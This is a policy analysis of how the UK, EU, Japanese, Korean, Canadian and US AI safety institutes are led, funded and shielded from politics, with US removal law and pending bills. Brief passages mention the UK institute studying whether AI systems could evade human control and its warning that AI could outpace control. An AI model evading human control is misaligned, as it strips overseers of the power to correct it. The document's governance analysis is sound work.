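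Britain has no close equivalent of section 208, the American criminal law on conflicts of interest, so arrangements like Hogarth's depend mainly on what the official and the department agree. Outsiders can judge such an agreement only if the department publishes its terms and the holdings the official has kept.

### Three directors

The chair is a part-time outsider, and a civil servant manages the institute as director. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office, where he led the domestic affairs team. He had earlier worked on Brexit and run the strategy team of the government's Covid taskforce, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025 he became the senior official responsible for all AI work in the institute's parent department, with his successor as director reporting to him.

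That successor was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported his appointment. Beaumont had led an AI research lab and advised on security policy in London and Washington, so he brought experience in technical management and knowledge of hazards that Ilott's résumé did not show.

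In June 2026 the department advertised for a permanent director through fair and open competition. The AI Security Institute's advert, *Director AISI*, required either a strong understanding of AI and its security risks or a proven ability to acquire such expertise quickly. Candidates also had to show that they could hold "difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it". Shortlisted candidates would do a take-home task, meet staff and face an interview panel. The department expected the new director to stay for three years, though this wasn't binding on either side.

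UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete took over in August and Beaumont went back to GCHQ. The timing suggests that de Zoete won this competition. If so, Ilott probably had a large say in the choice, because applicants were to contact his office about the vacancy.

De Zoete's career has been much more political than his predecessors'. He advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013 and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He was later Sunak's AI adviser, until July 2024, and led the work of setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. A Labour government then hired him as a part-time adviser on AI and investment (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He has also founded a technology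 company, but he isn't an AI researcher.

An American equivalent would be the Trump administration choosing one of President Biden's advisers to run the US institute. De Zoete's party history evidently didn't disqualify him. But he had helped create the body he now leads and was already working for its parent department, so his appointment isn't much evidence that the competition reached far beyond people senior officials knew.

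### The technical leaders

Two former OpenAI staff held the main technical posts for most of the institute's first three years. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined in April 2024 as a research director and became chief scientist (Irving, *Why I joined AISI*). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. From August 2025 she split her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI. She reported directly to him and the technology secretary (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

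Both gave up those posts in 2026. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he was returning to California for family reasons and would start a nonprofit there while continuing to advise the institute. The Cabinet Office said Leung stepped back at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution alongside her new post as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office promised a new AI adviser to the prime minister but announced no new chief technology officer.

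The institute had already planned a different structure. Alongside the director's job, it advertised for a chief research officer with a significant body of original work on frontier AI. The two lead about 200 staff as equals, with the researcher in charge of science and the director in charge of policy, national security and operations. The researcher can earn up to £240,000, compared with £162,500 for the director, according to the advert, AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*. This structure gives the researcher more power than a technical deputy to an administrator would have, because a director can't simply overrule someone of equal rank on a scientific question.

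It is doubtful whether anyone was chief research officer by late November. The institute credited its letter to the prime minister that month, about the limits of AI safety techniques, to its "Directors", de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer. A chief research officer would probably have signed it too. Burnikell had managed the institute's research and evaluation teams, and before that he was head of safety in Hogarth's taskforce, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. But most of his career has been in government programmes, such as the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees.

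The institute still had plenty of technical knowledge below the top. It had a large technical staff, and its leadership team in June 2026 included Chris Summerfield, a research director with a background at Google DeepMind and Oxford. It was weaker at the level where someone has to defend the staff's findings to ministers.

### Freedom without a statute

The AI Security Institute is legally part of its government department. It can hire freely because of exceptions to civil service rules on pay and nationality, and it has £66 million a year and the backing of the prime minister's office, according to its *About* page. Its founders wanted it to work "like a startup in the government".

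According to Irving, when the institute did something differently from the rest of government and got results, officials tended to allow it more freedom, so there was less friction over time. His account may be generous, since he had left by choice and was still recruiting for the institute. The institute could also lose this freedom after a public failure, or under a minister who didn't value the results.

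The British institute publishes much more freely than its American counterpart now does. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it released its findings on the model six days after Anthropic announced it. Security experts widely cited those findings, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished in The Indian Express.

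The prime minister can also decide that a document should be published. On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and his office put it on the government's website the next day. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the institute had warned him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

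The warning helped Burnham, who was arguing that day for an international agreement on AI. A prime minister who can ask for a helpful letter to be published could presumably keep an unhelpful one secret.

In 2026 the clearest threat to the institute's work came from abroad. In September the institute published a letter disclosing that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. Reports that month claimed that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that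 the institute can't compel a company to share a model. Even if a British government left the institute's scientists entirely free, they might therefore have no new models to test.

### A new name and two new prime ministers

Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped create the institute, left the civil service a few weeks later. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had spent two years advising on technology policy. De Zoete's job as Sunak's adviser had also ended. But Hogarth, Ilott, Leung and Irving all stayed at the institute, so the change of party had little effect on its leadership.

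In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also added a team on criminal misuse, according to Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. He was largely right, at least about the subjects it studies. More than a year later the institute was still studying whether AI systems could evade human control, a subject that someone trying to limit it to ordinary security would probably have cut.

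More changed after Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Within ten weeks it had a new director and Leung had left her full-time posts. But the search for a director began under Starmer, Beaumont was only an interim director, and Leung gave personal reasons for leaving. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved to the Cabinet Office with the institute, providing some continuity. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that breaking up the old department would cause uncertainty and loss of focus. That could have slowed the search for technical leaders, though nobody has shown that it did.

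The move also made the Cabinet Office responsible both for getting the civil service to use AI and for testing whether AI is dangerous, according to Computer Weekly. Burnham's new AI Taskforce, which is separate from Hogarth's old one, is meant to transform public services and increase growth. Lord Vallance chairs it, and it reports to Narayan and the head of the civil service (*AI to power change at the heart of government*). A bad test result could therefore embarrass the institute's own minister.

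### The European Union's office and its scientific panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office in 2024 inside its technology department, DG CONNECT. The office is a centre of expertise and also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can fine companies that break those rules.

The European Commission chose the first head of the EU AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, from its own staff. She is an economist who had directed DG CONNECT's work on AI and digital industry. The European Parliament has no vote on such appointments, and in spring 2024 several of its members pressed the Commission to explain how it would fill the post.

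The structure also included a lead scientific adviser, a role much like a chief scientist's. The Commission advertised the post in late 2024 but had reportedly not filled it by August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The Commission couldn't fine the companies behind those models for another year, which limited the harm from the delay. But the office spent that year working out how to judge them, when scientific advice would have been most useful.

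The Act gives outside experts firmer protection than it gives the office's staff. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel, and the Commission's rules of March 2025 allow it up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission selects them for their expertise in AI. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, take instructions from no one, and publicly declare their interests, unlike staff at the US institute.

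Hogarth could not have joined this panel while he owned part of Anthropic, and Christiano probably could not join it while he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The rule can also exclude university researchers who consult for AI companies.

The panel's main power is to issue a qualified alert under Article 90. If its members suspect, for example, that a model could help attackers shut down hospitals in several countries, they send the AI Office a reasoned account of the facts, and the Commission informs a board of national representatives. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission doesn't have to do any of this, though an alert can make the panel's warning hard to overlook.

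### Japan, South Korea and Canada

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The ministry announced Akiko Murakami as the institute's first executive director. She had been a researcher at IBM and then ran data strategy at the insurer Sompo Japan. A council of ministries coordinates the institute's work.

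South Korea put its institute inside a state-funded research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), in November 2024. The first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor of information security who had worked on AI ethics. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, authorises the science minister to operate such an institute. This makes it the only one of these national institutes with a basis in statute, but the Act does not require the minister to keep it running.

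Canada's institute, founded in November 2024, sits in the federal industry department, which appoints the official in charge. Much of its research goes through CIFAR, a nonprofit research organisation. The CIFAR programme's first co-directors were Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist, and Catherine Régis, a law professor. They are more independent of ministers than a civil servant would be, but they don't speak for the government.

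### The arrangements compared

The table includes the US institute for comparison. The last column describes practice, which for Japan, South Korea and Canada is inferred from each institute's parent organisation.

| Body | Who appoints the leader | Leader's background | Legal basis | Reports to | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Parent department for the director; ministers for the chair | Political adviser and technology founder | No statute | Cabinet Office ministers | Usually the institute; ministers could intervene |
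| EU AI Office | European Commission | Economist and career official (first head) | Commission decision and AI Act | DG CONNECT | Commission |
| Japanese institute | Host agency, with the economy ministry | Industry researcher and data executive (first head) | No statute of its own | Host agency and a council of ministries | Probably the host agency |
| South Korean institute | ETRI, with the science ministry | Professor of information security (first head) | AI Basic Act | ETRI and the science ministry | Probably ETRI |
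| Canadian institute | Industry department | Official; academics lead the CIFAR research | No statute | Industry department | Probably the department; academics for their own papers |
| US institute | Commerce Department, subject to the White House | Mechanical engineer (acting) | No statute | Director of NIST; reportedly also the White House | Commerce Department and White House |

None of these bodies requires its leader to be a frontier-model researcher. A legal basis can't fully explain stable leadership. The British and American institutes both lack a statute and answer to ministers or cabinet secretaries, but in 2026 the White House removed one director after four days, while Britain's directors moved on to other government jobs.

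Six cases are too few to show what explains the difference. Britain's directors are civil servants appointed by open competition, which makes it awkward for a minister to overturn the result. Britain also has no large frontier company of its own, since Google owns DeepMind, so its ministers have less reason to quarrel with one or to shield it from bad news. The UK institute is also richer and more prominent, which makes it more useful to a prime minister. A country that copied the British appointment process without these other conditions might not get the same result.

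The British arrangement may also have faced little political pressure so far. Sunak created the institute, Starmer made its chief technology officer his adviser, and Burnham used its warnings to support his diplomacy. The institute would face a harder test if it found one of the Burnham government's own AI systems unsafe while the Cabinet Office was urging every department to adopt that system.

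## Which safeguards protect an expert body, and do they work?

The British institute has kept its independence under prime ministers who found it useful, but formal safeguards matter most when leaders do not. The US institute has few such safeguards. Recent American experience suggests that rules protecting an agency's routine work hold up better than rules protecting its head.

### Nine safeguards and the ways around them

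Only Congress can abolish a body that it created by statute, and it can write the body's duties into the same law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that the US institute lacks formal authorisation from Congress. That is why a commerce secretary could change its name and purpose by announcement. But a statute doesn't guarantee an agency any staff. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the Department of Education's workforce by about half while the law that created the department stayed in force.

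Congress can also set qualifications by law. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have knowledge of emergency management and at least five years' executive experience. In May 2025 the administration put David Richardson in charge of the agency, though he had no background in emergency management. His title was "senior official performing the duties" of the administrator, so he never formally held the post and didn't have to meet its requirements. No law sets qualifications for the US institute's director.

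In an open competition, a minister's preferred candidate has to compete with others and be judged against published criteria. Officials can still write the criteria to suit that candidate, or delay the competition and leave an acting director in place. The US institute advertises its engineering posts, but the Commerce Department has not described any competition for director.

A fixed term can keep a director in post across an election, but by itself it only limits how long someone may serve, because a president can usually dismiss an official before the term ends. A rule allowing removal only for cause gives stronger protection, because leaders must show a failing such as neglect of duty. They can still get around that rule by alleging misconduct, or by leaving the official in place and giving the work to someone else. The director of the US institute has no known fixed term and no protection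 from removal without cause.

A duty to publish would have mattered most to the institute in 2026, when officials halted most of its assessments. US law imposes a similar duty on the sponsors of many clinical trials, who must post their results on a public register within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report, and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The regulator had not fined anyone. But researchers could at least count the missing results, because sponsors have to list a trial near its start. If an institute made a public listing at the start of each evaluation, outsiders could count the results it hadn't published.

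Scientific integrity rules forbid officials to alter findings for political reasons. Such rules cover the US institute through NIST and the Commerce Department, but a 2019 case in the same department showed their weakness. President Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and government forecasters in Birmingham contradicted him. Their parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, then issued an unsigned statement criticising them. An investigation found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken its integrity policy. He kept his job, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him to lead the agency. That year Trump also ordered agencies to make a senior appointee responsible for handling alleged breaches of his new rules on science.

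An outside scientific panel can criticise an agency's leaders because its members don't depend on them for a salary. The EU's panel can send formal alerts about dangerous models. But whoever appoints the members may be able to replace them. NIST has an advisory committee established by law, but it reviews the agency as a whole and doesn't check the institute's tests.

The last safeguard is a protected budget, which the US institute lacks because it depends on Congress for money every year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, draws its funding from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't use the annual budget to threaten it. But the bureau's head can still decline the money. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter.

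### Removal law after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused them of none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts left almost nothing of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the FTC's commissioners. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution's text and history allow Congress to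 limit such removals.

Roberts left one exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The US institute has an unusually good claim to it, because it can't fine a company, license a product or block a release. A government lawyer could reply that signing agreements and spending public money are executive acts too. In a line of cases going back to 1886, the Court also let Congress limit the removal of lower officials chosen by department heads, and the institute's director might fall into that group. Congress could therefore try to protect the director from removal without cause, but nobody can be confident that the protection would survive a challenge.

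A weaker rule would require a president to give notice and reasons. Congress applies this rule to inspectors general, the auditors inside federal agencies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate those who sued, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

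*Slaughter* concerned agency leaders, but most of the institute's testers are career staff. To dismiss a career official who has completed probation, an agency normally has to give notice and reasons, consider a reply, and defend its decision if the official appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In some cases the administration has skipped these steps, citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal district court in Manhattan, ruled against such firings in October 2026, Wagner reports in *Judge* (2026). He wrote that accepting the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". In June, the full Federal Circuit, an appeals court, had agreed to hear another challenge. *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026) describes this as a step that courts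 reserve for their most important cases. Whether Article II permits such firings will probably remain unsettled until higher courts rule.

The administration has also moved some career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders it can dismiss at will. OPM, the federal personnel agency, issued the rule in February 2026 and estimated that it would cover about 50,000 people who influence policy. Trump applied it to close to 8,000 of them on 3 June (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). Agencies had one week to carry out the change (Wagner 2026, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*).

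These officials lose the right to advance notice, to a reply and to an appeal before the board. Their own agencies, rather than an outside office, investigate their complaints of whistleblower retaliation, according to *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (National Law Review, 2026), a critical commentary, points out that the agency's general counsel, who may be a presidential appointee, may decide these complaints.

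OPM justifies the rule by saying that supervisors have great difficulty removing poor performers and that some officials deliberately subvert presidential orders. Luhby (2026), in *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*, also reports that a coalition of more than 30 unions and other groups had already sued over the underlying order and promised to challenge the rule. OPM says the rule bars political discrimination and mass layoffs. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* notes that OPM didn't explain what it would count as a loyalty test.

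It is unclear whether anyone at the US institute is among the 8,000. About 97% of them were at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale or in senior leadership, so the institute's most senior staff are senior enough to be included. A manager who negotiates agreements with companies might count as making policy, though an engineer who runs tests doesn't obviously do so. Many of the institute's staff have little job protection to lose, because they are on temporary appointments or still in a trial period.

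### Two dismissals in August 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official US employment figures. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The bureau routinely revises its estimates because some employers answer its survey late, though these revisions were unusually large. Within hours, Trump claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer.

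McEntarfer held a post created by statute, and the Senate had confirmed her to a four-year term by 86 votes to 8. Under the statute, a commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed", so her term didn't stop Trump from dismissing her. William Beach, who had held the job in Trump's first term, called the firing groundless and explained that a commissioner doesn't see the figures until the staff have finished them.

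The bureau's output held up well after Trump dismissed its head. The deputy commissioner, the career official William Wiatrowski, took over, and the bureau still published bad news for the president. On 5 September it reported that the economy had added only 22,000 jobs in August and had lost jobs in June. Trump's first choice as a permanent successor, the economist E.J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly report. The White House withdrew his nomination on 30 September, amid reported doubts among several Republican senators. A lapse in funding did more visible damage to the statistics. The bureau couldn't carry out its household survey during that autumn's government shutdown, so there is no official unemployment rate for October 2025.

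Things went worse at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Congress had recently made its director subject to Senate confirmation, and Susan Monarez was the first to be confirmed. The Senate approved her in late July 2025, and the White House dismissed her on 27 August. She later testified that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance and to dismiss career scientists. Kennedy denied telling her to approve the recommendations.

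Those recommendations came from an outside scientific panel. Kennedy had dismissed all 17 of its members in June and chosen their replacements. At least three senior CDC officials, including the chief medical officer, publicly resigned after Monarez's dismissal. Their resignations are much stronger evidence of a serious objection than the anonymous threats to resign at NIST. In December the new panel voted to stop recommending that every baby get the hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

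The table compares the two agencies' safeguards with those of the US institute.

| Safeguard | US institute, late 2026 | BLS, August 2025 | CDC, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | No | Yes | Yes, for the director's post |
| Senate vote on leader | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed term | None known | Four years | No |
| Removal only for cause | No | No | No |
| Duty to publish | No | Yes, monthly employment figures | No equivalent for vaccine advice |
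| Outside panel | NIST's general committee only | Disbanded earlier in 2025 | Yes, with all members replaced |
| Protected budget | No | No | No |
| Output after the leader's removal | Mostly halted from June | Continued | Continued, with changed advice |

Besides having a duty to publish, the BLS follows published methods on a calendar set in advance, so a missing or altered figure would be obvious. The CDC's vaccine advice depends on expert judgement, which a new panel can exercise differently without breaking any procedure. An AI evaluation falls somewhere between the two. A test can have a fixed protocol, but staff have to invent new tests as models change, and the public has no calendar for when to expect results.

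Two cases can't show that these rules caused the difference. Kennedy wanted to change vaccine policy, while Trump may have been satisfied with removing someone he blamed for bad news. The BLS might have fared differently under a commissioner who wanted to stop the monthly report.

### Do political appointees perform worse?

George W. Bush's budget office graded federal programmes from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. Using about 600 of these grades, the political scientist David Lewis found in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) that programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored roughly five points lower than those under career chiefs, after allowing for other differences between them. The grades came from the appointees' own administration, which had little reason to make them look bad.

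Career chiefs had usually worked longer in their bureaus and stayed longer in the job, and both were associated with higher scores. Appointees had more education and more varied experience, but neither was associated with better scores. A president may also send appointees to agencies already in trouble, which would lower their scores however well they managed. Lewis controlled for features of the programmes, but he couldn't assign managers at random.

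His findings apply only partly to the US institute. Prior experience at the institute can't count for much, because it was founded in 2023, and an outsider may know more about frontier models than anyone inside. Length of service is more relevant, because neither Burns nor Fall stayed long enough to learn the job, whatever kind of appointment they held.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, who found no partisan cycle in civil service departures, also studied the performance of procurement officers, who manage government contracts. They compared the same officer under presidents of the officer's own party and of the other party, which removes fixed differences between people, such as talent. When the president was from the other party, cost overruns on an officer's contracts were 8% higher than the average overrun. For example, if contracts typically ran 10% over budget, a mismatch would raise that to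 10.8%. The researchers think lower morale is the most likely explanation.

The effect is small and replacing experienced staff does harm too, though an administration could still use this finding to argue for hiring people who share its politics. Suppose a tester whose politics clash with the president's makes 8% fewer attempts to break a model, 276 instead of 300. If every attempt fails, the likely upper limit on the model's true rate of compliance rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. A team of 30 would lose much more if its only specialist in biological weapons left.

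Neither study measured whether officials reported the truth, which matters most in a testing body. A director can suppress an unwelcome finding and still run a programme that scores well or a contract that finishes on budget.

### Bills to put the US institute into law

At a hearing in January 2026, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who has led these efforts, argued that it would be "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the institute should have a basis in law but wanted it to focus on standards.

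In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Two weeks later, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, with co-sponsors from both parties. The table compares the draft with the U.S. House text of the narrower bill.

| Provision | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Security and Innovation Act |
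|---|---|---|
| Director | Commerce secretary "shall appoint a Director"; no qualifications | Must be "qualified to provide advice and leadership" |
| Hiring | Technical experts outside normal pay rules, with no limit on number | The same, but "not more than 15 personnel" |
| Publication | Summaries of private auditors' findings | Director may publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate" |
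| Money | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | $20 million a year for six years |
| Expiry | After three years | After five years |

Neither text gives the director a fixed term or any protection from removal, so the White House could have removed Collin Burns under either. The narrower bill's requirement that the director be qualified is easy to meet, because the commerce secretary would decide who qualifies.

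The pay provision would make a real difference because the commerce secretary could pay these experts up to the vice-president's statutory salary, far above the institute's current ceiling. The draft would also delete a limit of 15 from NIST's own law, which suggests NIST already has this power on a small scale.

The narrower bill would let the director decide what to publish without anyone's approval, but a director who can be dismissed at any time may not publish against the White House's wishes. Both bills would keep information that a company provides secret unless the company agreed to release it. Lawyers might argue over whether that covers test results based on a company's unreleased model. A Chinese open-weight model would not raise this problem, so the institute might still publish verdicts mainly on foreign developers.

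Both texts would improve the institute's access to decisions. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The institute's senior staff would have less reason to move to the White House to be heard.

Under the draft, large AI developers and the private auditors who check them would pay fees that the institute could spend without waiting for Congress. That would protect its budget from politicians but make it depend partly on the companies it tests. The institute would also license those auditors, which looks much more like executive power than testing a model does. It could therefore lose its best claim to the exception in *Slaughter*.

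When the House Science Committee approved the narrower bill on 25 June, Obernolte withdrew his amendments to raise its funding to $100 million a year and lift the limit on experts, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Some companies and members of Congress opposed the broader draft, and many observers thought it unlikely to pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The draft's most disputed part would override many state AI laws.

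The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been filed as one bill. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills, each for the committee responsible for its subject, and the safety rules for frontier developers went into a separate FRONTIER Act. Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of these bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said that a combined bill might get a vote in December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

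*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They have reason to revive the institute's bill, which their members supported in committee. Zoe Lofgren said she would have backed the larger budget, FedScoop reports. But Trump can veto a bill that limits his control of the institute, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats could more easily use the institute's annual funding bill to require it to publish, because the president needs Congress to pass spending bills.

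Congress might also give the most important testing to another agency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced on 10 November, that would require developers to let the NSA review powerful models before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. This would end the government's reliance on voluntary access, but the reviewers would work for an intelligence agency that is used to keeping its findings secret.

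### Protecting a closed circle of experts

Rules that insulate an expert body from politics protect whoever holds its posts when the rules take effect. If Congress had given the institute's 2024 leaders long terms and control over their successors, critics of effective altruism would have had good reason to object. The same rules would be just as troubling if they protected a group that dismissed the risk of catastrophe. Experts who choose their own colleagues and reviewers can keep making the same mistake for years, and voters have no direct way to correct it.

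Kennedy made this kind of argument when he dismissed the vaccine panel, saying that conflicts of interest had plagued it and that it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. Disclosure rules and recusals could have dealt with particular conflicts. Replacing all 17 members himself did not open up a closed circle, because it put the panel's membership under one person's control.

Some safeguards are less likely than others to entrench experts who are wrong. A duty to publish protects findings without keeping any particular person in office, and it gives outsiders material they can use to show that the experts are wrong. Allowing removal only for cause entrenches people more, so it makes most sense for jobs with short terms and narrow duties, such as deciding whether a test followed its protocol.

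Staggered terms can also bring in new members without letting one president replace most of the panel. If nine members served nine-year terms and one left each year, a president would normally replace four of them in a four-year term, one short of a majority. This works only if the president can't dismiss the rest. There is a good argument that a panel that reviews evidence and has no power over companies exercises no executive power, so it may be one of the few bodies whose members Congress can still protect from dismissal.
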